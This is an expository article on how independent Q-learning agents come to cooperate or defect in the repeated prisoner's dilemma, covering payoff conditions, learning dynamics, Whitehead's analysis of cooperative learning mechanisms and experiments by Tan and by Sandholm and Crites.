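# Cooperation between reinforcement learners in the prisoner's dilemma: what it requires when each learner sees only its own rewards

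## What does the prisoner's dilemma ask of a learner that sees only its own rewards?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher designed the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and game theorists still use it as the standard small model of a clash between individual and joint interest. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own return, some pairs settle into cooperation and others into defection. The outcome depends on factors including how much the agents remember, how often they experiment, what values they start from, and whether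 there are two separate agents or one agent playing both sides.

### A single round

The two players choose at the same time, so neither knows the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoffs; the game is symmetric, so the other player faces the same table.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The ordering T > R > P > S makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors also add a condition on the sums. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006), for example, requires 2P < T + S < 2R. The condition T + S < 2R ensures that two players earn less by taking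 turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. With the numbers above, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns a reward of 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection earns more in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant action. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and get 5 instead of 3.

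The dominance argument for defection uses only a player's own payoffs, so a player can follow it without knowing the other's motives. A learner that perfectly estimated its own returns from a single round would also defect. Cooperation between self-interested learners therefore has to come from what happens across rounds or from errors in their estimates.

### Repetition makes cooperation possible

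In the repeated game, a player cares about its payoffs across rounds. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the next round counts relative to this one. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also interpret γ as the probability that the game continues after each round. The uncertain ending matters because if both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

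Now let both players follow grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating collects

R + γR + γ²R + … = R / (1 − γ).

A player who defects now collects T once, and P in every later round:

T + γP + γ²P + … = T + γP / (1 − γ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − γ) ≥ T + γP / (1 − γ). Multiplying through by 1 − γ gives R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP, and rearranging gives

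γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for γ is 2/4 = 0.5, which corresponds to a game that lasts two rounds on average. At γ = 0.9, continued cooperation against grim trigger is worth 30 and defection 14. At γ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so grim trigger no longer sustains cooperation. The threat to defect forever is credible, because once the other player has started defecting for good, cooperating alone yields 0 a round instead of 1.

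So a patient pair can sustain cooperation without altruism or a contract, but it can also sustain many other outcomes. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, since defection is the best reply to unconditional defection. As Albrecht and colleagues summarise the "folk theorems" of game theory, sufficiently patient players can support any achievable combination of returns in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what the other could hold it down to, which in this game is P. Some of these equilibria are lopsided. For example, two players might cooperate for two rounds and let player A exploit player B in every third, for averages of about 3.7 and 2, and B would still prefer this to permanent defection at 1.

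Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but does not lead learners to choose it. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a practical consequence for designers of learning algorithms. Several algorithms are proven to converge to an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma guarantees a payoff of 1 when 3 was available. Designers can't simply apply the same method to the repeated game, because the proof has the players sample from a list of equilibria until they match, and the repeated game has infinitely many. The equilibrium a pair of learners reaches, if any, depends on the path their learning takes.

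### Three strategies that recur

Grim trigger is one of a few strategies that depend only on the previous round. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players took the same action last round and otherwise defects. The table shows what each strategy does after every outcome, with the player's own last action listed first.

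| Strategy | Both cooperated | Cooperated, other defected | Defected, other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Two players who both use any one of the last three strategies can cooperate indefinitely, but the strategies respond differently to a single accidental defection, and learners that experiment produce such accidents all the time. After one, two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each retaliating for the other's last defection. Two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation. A player can exploit this leniency and suffer only one bad round, so Pavlov needs a higher γ than grim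 trigger does to sustain cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no γ below 1 is high enough.

### How a Q-learner updates

Nobody gives a reinforcement learner the payoff table. It acts, receives a number and adjusts. Q-learning, the algorithm that much of this literature studies, does so by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. The estimate, or Q-value, stands for the discounted return from taking that action now and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. When the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and finds itself in state s′, it applies the rule

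Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

In one example, a memory-one learner, whose state is the pair of actions from the previous round, has learning rate α = 0.1 and discount factor γ = 0.9. Both players have just cooperated. The learner's estimates in that state are 20 for defecting and 19.6 for cooperating, so it defects. The other player cooperates, and the learner receives 5, the highest payoff in the game. But the new state is "defected, other cooperated", which the learner values at only 12 from past experience. This round therefore gives defecting a value of 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8, and the learner's estimate for defecting drops from 20 to 20 + 0.1 × (15.8 − 20) = 19.58. Cooperating now has the higher estimate, so the learner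 will cooperate the next time both have cooperated.

A memoryless learner cannot make this correction. It has only one state, so Waltman and Kaymak set γ to 0, which reduces the update rule to Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αr. With α = 0.1, if such a learner values defection at 2 and earns 5 by defecting, its estimate rises to 2.3. The other player's response affects later payoffs, but the learner cannot attribute that effect to the defection that provoked the response.

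A learner that always takes the action with the highest Q-value might never discover that another is better, so it also has to explore. Under an ε-greedy rule, it takes the highest-valued action except with a small probability ε. In Waltman and Kaymak's work, and in that of Albrecht and colleagues, the learner then picks at random among all actions, including the preferred one, so with two actions and ε = 0.1 it departs from its preferred action in 5% of rounds. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025), it always takes the other action, which raises the figure to 10%, so the same ε produces twice as many accidental defections. The main alternative, Boltzmann exploration, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a "temperature", so the learner experiments more when the two values are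 close. At τ = 1, it picks the worse action about 27% of the time if the values differ by 1, and less than 1% of the time if they differ by 5.

### Why a second learner breaks the proof

For a single learner in a fixed environment, Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate, α, at a suitable pace. Setting α to 1/k at the k-th trial of an action meets the learning-rate condition; a constant α does not, though practitioners commonly use one. The guarantee also requires the environment to be a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, by a rule that never changes.

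An independent learner treats the other player as part of its environment. If the other player is learning too, the rule that determines the learner's rewards changes, and Albrecht and colleagues treat this non-stationarity as a central problem of the field. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can make the learner rank the two actions wrongly. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. In a single round, cooperating then returns 3p on average and defecting returns 1 + 4p, so defecting returns more at any given p. But the learner never measures both actions at the same moment. If it mostly cooperated while p was 0.9 and mostly defected while p was 0.2, its average rewards are about 2.7 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting. Each average was accurate when the learner collected it, but cooperating looks better only because the other player was cooperating more often when the learner tried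 it.

The guarantee can fail even if we look only at the end of the process, when both players have stopped changing. Waltman and Kaymak show that memoryless Q-learners converge on cooperation under some conditions. This seems impossible, because each player then faces a fixed environment and so should have found a best reply to the other. A pair of best replies is a Nash equilibrium, which for memoryless learners, who cannot punish, would have to be mutual defection. Waltman and Kaymak examined this reasoning because earlier experiments, including their own on firms choosing output levels, had produced the cooperation it seems to rule out. The convergence theorems that do cover several simultaneous learners apply to restricted settings, such as two-action games between players that climb their own payoff gradient.

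Q-learning can still succeed when its convergence proof no longer applies. Albrecht and colleagues ran two independent Q-learners in a grid world where the agents had to collect one item singly and a heavier one together. The pair learned the best joint plan sooner than a central learner that controlled both agents, which had to explore 36 joint actions in every state instead of 6 per agent. But the interests of those two agents largely coincided. In the prisoner's dilemma, a stable outcome can still be bad for both players, so convergence alone would be little evidence that they had learned to cooperate.

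### What "only its own rewards" leaves out

Researchers describe two rather different learners as seeing only their own rewards.

In the strict version of the problem, a learner observes only its own actions and payoffs. Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information*, call this minimal information and note that it rules out many published algorithms, including those that model the opponent's behaviour from its observed actions. Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless agents also meet this condition, since they do not know what the opponent did in the previous period.

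In a looser version, the learner also observes the other player's past actions. Its state can include those actions, but it still updates only on its own rewards. Bertrand and colleagues study learners of this kind. The textbook definition of independent learning allows both versions, because a learner's own "observations" may or may not include the other player's last move.

A third kind of learner also has information about the other's rewards, policy or learning rule. It can try opponent shaping, which means choosing its behaviour for the effect on what the other will learn, and it can plan a punishment. DiGiovanni and Zell observe that a player who doesn't know the other's payoffs cannot compute a jointly efficient outcome in advance, and does not know which of its own actions would hurt the other. Planning to use grim trigger, for example, requires knowing that defection hurts the other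 player.

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in most games, the strict and looser versions are nearly equivalent, provided the learner remembers its last payoff. The four payoffs are all different, so the learner can work out both players' actions from its own payoff. A payoff of 0 means that it cooperated and the other defected, and a 5 means the reverse. Crandall and colleagues build on this idea in an algorithm for repeated games in general, which uses the learner's previous action and previous reward as its state in place of the other's unseen action. A player can also follow tit-for-tat without observing its partner, by cooperating after a 3 or a 5 and defecting after a 0 or a 1. Pavlov is an even more natural fit, as its other name, "win-stay, lose-shift", suggests. The player repeats its last action after a 3 or a 5 and changes it after a 0 or a 1, which gives the Pavlov row of the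 strategy table.

A learner can infer its partner's action from its own reward only while payoffs are exact. With enough random noise in the rewards, a 0 and a 3 become hard to tell apart, and a player who sees the other's actions has an advantage again. Still, in the plain two-player game, having memory matters more than seeing the partner's actions. A memoryless learner gains nothing from watching its partner, because it cannot act on what it saw. DiGiovanni and Zell give the example of a partner that copies the learner's last action. A learner that models this partner as a fixed mixture of cooperation and defection will conclude that it should always defect, and it will earn 1 a round when it could have earned 3 by cooperating.

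### One table or two

"Self-play" also has two meanings. Albrecht and colleagues separate algorithm self-play, in which all players run the same learning algorithm, from policy self-play, in which a single policy trains directly against itself. DiGiovanni and Zell use the term for copies of one algorithm. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a broader definition that includes training against past versions of oneself. For Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma, the distinction is whether the players share Q-values. In shared-table self-play, both players act from one set, while separate learners run the same algorithm but each keep and update their own.

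Bertrand and colleagues use one table for both players. In each round, both players look up their action in it by the previous round's moves, each listing its own move first, and the algorithm then updates the entry for the first player's action. Suppose both have just cooperated and neither explores. They are in the same state, so they take the same action, and their states match again in the next round. The payoffs T and S therefore never occur, and the learner receives only 3s and 1s. With exploration, T and S do occur, but rarely. If each player departs from its preferred action 5% of the time, their actions differ in 9.5% of the rounds that follow a matching one.

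Separate learners are not coupled in this way. They explore at different times and build up different histories, so when one comes to prefer cooperating after a mutual defection, the other may still prefer to defect and collect a payoff of 5. Both kinds of learner receive only the information about their partner that their state contains, so by the previous section's standard they have equally little. The shared table helps by coupling the players' behaviour. Two companies that each train their own pricing software are separate learners, even if they bought the same product, and a theorem about a shared table does not by itself cover them.

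## What did Whitehead's 1991 analysis of cooperation show?

In *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Whitehead (1991) analysed how long a learner takes to find a reward by trial and error, and how much time it saves when other agents help. He studied two "cooperative mechanisms", or ways that one agent's knowledge can speed another's learning. In the first, a critic comments on the learner's actions, and in the second, the learner watches other agents at work. A five-page version from the same year, *Complexity and Cooperation in Q-Learning*, presents the same two algorithms. This early work doesn't address the prisoner's dilemma, and no agent in it gains from another's loss. It still matters for the dilemma because two learners can't come to prefer mutual cooperation until they have happened to try it.

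### Why the first search is a random walk

Whitehead's learner receives a reward of 1 for entering a goal state and 0 for everything else, and all its Q-values start at 0. Before it first reaches the goal, every update combines a reward of 0 with a next state valued at 0, so every Q-value stays at 0. Since all actions are tied, the learner picks among them at random. The first success changes only the Q-value for the final step, because every earlier step led to a state that the learner still valued at 0. The time to the first success is therefore a lower bound on the time to learn the whole path.

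To calculate that time, Whitehead assumed a regular world in which every action has an inverse and no state is more than k steps from the goal. Every state fewer than k steps away has the same mix of actions that lead towards the goal, lead away from it, or leave the distance unchanged. At k steps, actions that would lead further away leave the distance unchanged instead. Only the distance to the goal matters, so the search reduces to a random walk along a line.

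Leave aside the actions that never change the distance. Let w be the probability that a random step leads away from the goal, and h(d) the expected number of steps needed to get from distance d to distance d − 1. At the edge, each try succeeds with probability 1 − w, so h(k) = 1/(1 − w). Anywhere else, the learner takes one step, and with probability w it lands at d + 1, from where it has to come back to d and start again:

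h(d) = 1 + w [h(d + 1) + h(d)].

Writing ρ for w/(1 − w) and solving for h(d) gives

h(d) = 1/(1 − w) + ρ h(d + 1).

If w is above one half, ρ is above 1, and each further layer of states multiplies the waiting time instead of merely adding to it. At exactly one half, each layer adds two steps. Below one half, the outer layers hardly matter, because the learner seldom drifts that far. For a goal i steps away, adding up h(1) to h(i) gives the expected time to the first success:

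[w / (2w − 1)²] ρ^(k−i) (ρ^i − 1) − i / (2w − 1).

Whitehead's lower bound has this form, multiplied by a constant that accounts for actions that don't change the distance. If half of all random actions didn't change it, the search would take twice as long.

Whitehead plotted the bound for a goal 10 steps away, with k up to 100 and w between 0.45 and 0.55. At 0.51 the search time soon climbs out of reach, and at 0.55 it does so almost immediately. Working out the formula above for three values of w shows how fast:

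| Greatest distance k | w = 0.50 | w = 0.51 | w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 310 steps | 436 steps | about 2,500 steps |
| 40 | 710 steps | about 1,600 steps | about 146,000 steps |
| 100 | 1,910 steps | about 22,500 steps | about 25 billion steps |

Whitehead describes a learner that takes a bad action with probability 0.55 as only 10% more likely to take a bad action than a good one. The difference between 0.55 and 0.45 is ten percentage points, but a bad action is 22% more likely, since the ratio ρ, which drives the growth, is 1.22.

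Whitehead argued that w is often above one half in practice, giving the example of a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random. Most of its actions will be useless or make matters worse, because the parts have to go on in a certain order. In a two-dimensional grid, the number of states grows only as the square of the depth, so the search time is exponential in the square root of the number of states, which Whitehead calls "moderately exponential".

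The result depends heavily on the reward scheme and the starting values. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change to either makes the search tractable. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) explains the change to the rewards, which gives the learner −1 for every step and 0 at the goal. With |A| actions and |S| states, on the order of |A||S|² steps are then enough, even when the starting values are zero. The estimated value of each action the learner tries falls below zero while the values of untried actions stay at zero, so the learner keeps turning to actions it has not tried.

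A starting value of zero is pessimistic if rewards are positive and optimistic if they are negative. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) also makes this point about altered rewards. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a memoryless learner that starts from zero and happens to defect first will rank defection above cooperation, which it hasn't tried, even if defecting earned only 1. Subtracting 6 from every payoff doesn't change the players' incentives, but the first defection now earns −1 or −5, so the learner will try cooperating next.

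### Learning from a critic

Whitehead considered other remedies, such as giving the learner a rough controller in advance or letting it practise in a model of the world. Providing a controller requires knowledge of the task, and a model that the learner must build itself doesn't help on the crucial first trial. Whitehead looked instead at help from other agents.

In Learning with an External Critic, a critic observes the learner and comments on a fraction f of its actions, with a reward of +c if the action was optimal and −c if it was not. The learner keeps these comments apart from the rewards of the task. It stores them in a bias function B, a decaying average that it updates after taking action a in state s:

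B(s, a) ← (1 − ψ) B(s, a) + ψ × (the critic's reward).

The constant ψ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new comments replace old ones. The learner chooses the action with the highest Q + B. With ψ = 0.5 and c = 1, a single criticism lowers an action's bias from 0 to −0.5, so the next time the learner is in that state it will try a different action, even though all its Q-values are still zero. When the critic makes no comment, the critic's reward counts as 0 and the bias shrinks, so the learner gradually forgets advice that the critic no longer repeats.

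Whitehead bounds the expected search time by k × |S| × b / f, where b is the number of actions in each state. We can roughly derive this bound if we ignore the fading of old advice. A learner that takes k praised actions in a row must reach the goal, so any k steps that fail to reach it include at least one action on which the critic has not yet commented. There are |S| × b state-action pairs, and each needs 1/f tries on average before the critic comments on it. Whitehead calls the bound linear in the size of the state space, which is right when k is fixed, but on a square grid k grows with the number of states.

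Whitehead also calls the bound weak. For 10,000 states, a depth of 100, four actions and a critic who comments on one step in ten, it is 40 million steps. That is far fewer than 25 billion, but an unaided learner with w = 0.51 needs only about 22,500 steps for its first success. The bound is loose partly because the learner receives criticism of a step only after it has moved to a neighbouring state, where the criticism is of no use.

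The remedy is to go back. Suppose the learner has an inverse model, meaning that it knows which action undoes the last one, and the critic comments on every step. If a random action leads towards the goal with probability g, the learner makes 1/g − 1 mistakes on average before each step of progress. Each mistake costs two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. The expected time to cover i steps is then at most

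(2/g − 1) × i.

With g = 0.45 and a goal i = 10 steps away, this comes to about 34 steps, regardless of the size of the state space. A learner that cannot undo its actions can start again instead. If it abandons each attempt after m steps, Whitehead's bound is m × i / g, or about 444 steps for m = 20. Starting again at the first criticism also makes the time linear in i.

These gains depend on a competent critic, since bad comments will bias a learner that trusts them in the wrong direction. Nunes and Oliveira, in *On Learning by Exchanging Advice*, later found a similar weakness when agents controlling simulated traffic lights took advice from better-scoring peers. Advice could speed up learning, but bad advice or blind reliance on advice could disrupt it.

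### Learning by watching

In Whitehead's second algorithm, Learning By Watching, the learner sees every other agent's state, action and reward at each step and updates its Q-values as if the experience were its own. It does not need a critic. Even novices can help each other this way, because they search different places and all learn from what any one of them discovers. In a population of n novices, the expected time to learn the path falls towards its minimum at a rate of order 1/n.

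The search time still grows exponentially with the greatest distance. At w = 0.55, extending that distance from 40 to 100 multiplies the search time by about 170,000. If the time fell in exact proportion to n, the population would have to grow by the same factor to keep the time constant. A skilled role model helps much more. If an expert solves the same tasks in parallel and the novice restarts whenever it has failed for long enough, the search time no longer depends on the size of the state space.

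Whitehead describes the time as linear in the length of the path. Working through the one-step update by hand suggests that learning is slower than that, because each demonstration carries the value of the goal back by only one state. A 10-step path would take 10 demonstrations of 10 steps each, or 100 steps, which is still far fewer than a blind search would need.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent Versus Cooperative Agents*, Tan (1993) tested several kinds of sharing in simulation. Hunters chased randomly moving prey around a grid. They received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move, and they could see prey only within a limited distance.

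In one experiment, two hunters told each other what they saw, which helped them catch prey sooner when they could see far enough. At the shortest range it made training slower, because a short-sighted hunter could not keep the prey in view for long enough to guide its partner. In another experiment, hunters shared what they had learned. Some pairs used a single policy that both updated, some averaged their policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps, and some replayed each other's successful hunts. Over the 500 trials that Tan plotted, all of them learned faster than hunters working alone, and novices who replayed an expert's hunts did best. But sharing did not improve the hunters' final performance, which was the same for all the methods.

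Tan's single policy is an early example of a shared table. Each hunter could capture prey alone, so the benefit came from two hunters supplying twice as many updates, not from the coupling between learners that matters in the prisoner's dilemma.

The results were different for joint hunts, where capturing a prey took two hunters. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters each learned to head for the nearest prey, and they failed whenever they chose different ones. Hunters who could also see their partner started more slowly because they had many more situations to learn about, but they overtook the independent pair. Pairs who also shared what they saw started slowest but finished best, and they were still ahead of the independent hunters after 10,000 trials.

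Tan notes that cooperation here emerges from greedy learners. The hunters who merely watched their partners updated only on their own rewards, so they resemble a prisoner's-dilemma player who sees the other's actions. But a capture rewarded both hunters, and neither could get more reward by leaving the other to hunt alone, so their difficulty was coordination.

Tan expected these conclusions to hold for learning agents in general, but more recent evidence suggests some caution, at least about pooling everything. Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, compared independent and centralised Q-learning in a predator-prey grid that limited the agents' speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse, even when the agents could observe everything.

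### The same mechanisms in a conflict of interest

Whitehead assumes that agents live in a "benevolent society", where critics want the learner to succeed and role models don't mind being copied. The theorems concern how quickly a learner finds a known kind of success, and they give no reason to expect cooperation when defecting earns a higher reward. The word "cooperative" makes this limit easy to overlook. Nunes and Oliveira review Whitehead's work alongside an experiment on teaching a Q-learner in the prisoner's dilemma, which is reasonable because their subject is teaching methods.

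The critic has to praise optimal actions, so in the dilemma someone must decide for whom they should be optimal. A memoryless learner whose partner is currently cooperating might have Q-values of 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. A critic that judges by the learner's own payoff will condemn cooperation and make defection even more attractive, while one that judges by the pair's total payoff will praise cooperation. Each bias lies between −c and +c, so the second critic can overcome the gap of 2 only if c is greater than 1, or greater than (T − R)/2 in general. The learner then cooperates because the critic's biases outweigh its payoffs, which is much like changing its rewards.

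When the game is repeated, a selfish critic has some reason to praise cooperation, but only if the partner's strategy rewards it. A patient learner does better by cooperating with a partner who plays grim trigger, but cooperating with one who always defects is always a mistake. The critic therefore has to know the partner's strategy, and if the partner is also learning, advice that was once good may become wrong. Whitehead's critic has a much easier job because the goal doesn't move.

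Learning by watching others causes problems sooner. If a memoryless learner watches many pairs in which a random half of the players cooperate, it sees an average reward of 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The more pairs it watches, the faster and more surely it learns to defect. A lone learner can overrate cooperating because it tries the two actions at different times. A watcher avoids this error because it sees both actions under the same conditions, so it correctly ranks defecting higher.

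A watcher with memory could learn something more useful, that defection provokes defection. But Whitehead's role model solves the same task as the learner, and in the dilemma the partner is part of that task. A role model that earns 5 a round by exploiting a partner who always cooperates sets a disastrous example for a learner who faces grim trigger. In *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Price and Boutilier later developed a form of learning by watching in which the observer learns about its own abilities from a mentor with similar ones, but similar abilities are not enough if the other player responds differently to the observer and the mentor.

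Sharing knowledge can also become a dilemma. Tan found that it requires extra communication, so an agent might prefer to receive knowledge without sharing its own. Cunningham and Cao (2012), in *Non-Reciprocating Sharing Methods in Cooperative Q-Learning Environments*, dropped the usual assumption that every agent follows the same sharing strategy and studied how outsiders can exploit groups of cooperative learners to improve their own learning.

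Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, started from this kind of exploitation. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, T = 10, R = 2, P = −5 and S = −10. A designer programs all the agents to cooperate, and then a newcomer arrives whose own designer cares only about its payoff. The newcomer defects and gains 10 from each encounter with a cooperator, who loses 10. Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed building in some agents that respond to a defection by defecting from then on, and making sure everyone knows about them.

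The threat of punishment gives a newcomer a motive to behave if it can reason about the threat, but a learner that sees only its own rewards has to be punished before it can respond. Brafman and Tennenholtz treated such learners separately, giving each one a teacher that plays the game with it. Unlike Whitehead's critic, this teacher has no separate way to give praise or blame, so it has to influence the learner through its own moves.

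### Finding cooperation by accident

Blind search is difficult in the prisoner's dilemma, as it is in Whitehead's analysis, but here the reason is that two learners have to try cooperation in the same round. Depth is not an obstacle, because a memory-one learner has only four states and two actions.

Suppose both learners prefer to defect, but each cooperates with probability 0.05. Both then cooperate in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of rounds, and exactly one cooperates in 9.5%. So of every 39 rounds in which anyone cooperates, 38 leave the cooperator with nothing. The chance that five given rounds in a row all bring mutual cooperation is 0.0025⁵, about 1 in 10 trillion, so at a million rounds a second the pair would wait roughly four months for such a run.

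Not every learner needs an unbroken run of mutual cooperation. Take two memoryless learners with a learning rate of 0.1, each cooperating in 5% of rounds. Cooperating then earns 0.15 on average and defecting 1.2, so suppose their Q-values start there. After n rounds of mutual cooperation, the estimate for cooperating is 3 − 2.85 × 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 1.2 at n = 5. Rounds of mutual defection in between don't change that estimate, but cooperating alone lowers it. If we hold the value of defecting at 1.2, the chance that both learners cooperate in five successive rounds where at least one does is 1/39⁵, or about 1 in 90 million.

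Learners with memory can learn the value of cooperation by combining shorter runs, because Q-learning passes value back from each state to the one before. The figure of 1 in 10 trillion therefore roughly indicates how rarely two habitual defectors will experience the rewards of lasting cooperation, not how long cooperation takes to emerge.

A shared signal that made both learners experiment in the same rounds would improve these odds without favouring either player. Both would cooperate in 5% of rounds, twenty times as often, and the chance of five such rounds in a row would rise to about 1 in 3 million. Watching others would help much less. In each round, a learner watching 400 such pairs would see about one pair cooperate, but also 38 lone cooperators who earned 0. Its estimates would still settle at 0.15 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

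## What happened when independent learners were put in social dilemmas?

Two learners that already defect rarely reach cooperation by chance, but when learners are new, their early exploration could lead to any outcome. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Q-learners in the repeated game. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had difficulty when the other player was also learning. Barto, who led the project that supported Crites, describes the experiments in more detail in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (1996).

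The payoffs were T = 0.5, R = 0.3, P = 0.1 and S = 0, one-tenth of those in the earlier examples. Each game ran for 300,000 rounds, and only the last 100 counted towards the result. Sandholm and Crites averaged the results of 100 games for each pairing and usually set γ to 0.95 to encourage cooperation.

Some learners kept their Q-values in a lookup table, with a separate entry for each action after each recent history. Others used a recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its earlier activity back in as input and so can, in principle, retain information about moves from long ago. All of them used Boltzmann exploration, with a temperature of 5 × 0.999ⁿ after n rounds. They stopped exploring once the temperature fell below 0.01, after about 6,200 rounds, or 2% of the run.

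### Learning against tit-for-tat

The best reply to tit-for-tat depends on γ. A player who always cooperates earns R / (1 − γ). One who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns T, S, T, S and so on, which is worth (T + γS) / (1 − γ²). Cooperating is better than alternating when

γ > (T − R) / (R − S),

and alternating is better than always defecting when

γ > (P − S) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, the thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4. Grim trigger sustains cooperation when γ is at least 0.5, but tit-for-tat requires a higher γ because a defector can restore cooperation by accepting the payoff S once.

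Sandholm and Crites ran a lookup-table learner at 19 values of the discount factor γ, from 0.05 to 0.95, with 100 games at each. It always defected at values up to 0.2, alternated between defecting and cooperating from 0.25 to 0.65, and cooperated from 0.7 upwards. Its play was optimal in all 1,900 games, though at 0.25 alternating and defecting are equally good.

Tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule, so a learner that plays against it and remembers the last round faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The environment is also deterministic, and Waltman and Kaymak note that Q-learning's estimates can converge in such environments even with a constant learning rate. The learner only needs to discover that defecting leads to a less valuable state, which doesn't require understanding reciprocity.

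The recurrent networks also learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but they took tens of thousands of rounds, compared with thousands for the tables.

### Two learners at once

When two learners played each other, clear cooperation seldom emerged, despite the high discount factor. The results depended on how the players stored their Q-values:

| Pairing | Joint payoff | How the players divided it |
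|---|---|---|
| Two lookup tables | Much higher than in the other pairings | Sometimes unequally, but neither player exploited the other completely |
| Two recurrent networks | Low | Equally |
| One of each | Low | Any unequal pattern favoured the lookup table |

The unequal outcomes were repeating loops. In one, a player cooperated in every round while the other alternated between cooperating and defecting. This gives the first player an average of 0.15 a round and the second 0.4. Their total of 0.55 is close to the 0.6 they would get from full cooperation, so the pair would look almost perfectly cooperative if judged only by joint payoff. The exploited player still earns more than the 0.1 it would get from permanent mutual defection, which may help explain why such loops could last.

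Barto suggests that the networks did badly because they needed more examples, and so longer exploration. The timing supports this, since exploration on the standard schedule ended before networks typically learned to cooperate even with tit-for-tat. Raising the learning rate from 0.2 to 1 also increased cooperation between networks. The schedule suited the tables but may have been too short for the networks, so the comparison doesn't show that networks are inherently worse at cooperating.

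Barto's project also included a task in which several learners shared the same interests. Four Q-learners each controlled one elevator in a simulated ten-storey building, and all of them learned from a common measure of passengers' waiting times. The problem had at least 10²² states, compared with four for a memory-one player in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet in heavy downward traffic, the average wait with separate controllers was 14.9 seconds, compared with 15.1 for the best conventional method tested and 14.4 for controllers that shared one set of networks. Having several learners at once makes the environment non-stationary in both tasks, so non-stationarity alone can't explain the poor results in the dilemma, where the conflict of interest also matters.

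### Memory, exploration and starting values

Sandholm and Crites gave their lookup-table players histories of one, two or three rounds. When one player had a longer history than the other, it did slightly better on average. But the players cooperated most when both remembered only one round.

This seems to conflict with Sandholm and Crites's summary that agents with longer histories "fared best". Both findings can be true if "fared best" refers to a player's own payoff, because a player can gain an advantage over its partner without the pair cooperating more.

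A longer history also leaves the learner with less experience of each state. One round of history gives four possible states, two rounds give 16 and three give 64. If a learner spread its 6,200 exploratory rounds evenly, it would visit each state about 1,550 times with one round of history and about 97 times with three. A longer history allows more elaborate strategies, but the learner has to estimate many more values before it can use them.

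When Sandholm and Crites slowed the cooling by raising the temperature's decay factor from 0.999 to 0.9999, exploration lasted about 62,000 rounds. Pairs then cooperated more and fell into a wider variety of partly cooperative loops, while faster cooling led to more defection.

When neither player explored, the outcome depended on the starting Q-values. Cooperation was frequent, but this doesn't mean that the players had learned its advantages. The Q-values started at random between 0 and 1, which was pessimistic, because with γ = 0.95 permanent mutual cooperation is worth 6 and even permanent mutual defection is worth 2. If both players happened to prefer cooperating after mutual cooperation, their estimates for it would rise each time they repeated it, and neither would have a reason to try defecting. Both players would start with that preference by chance in a quarter of pairs.

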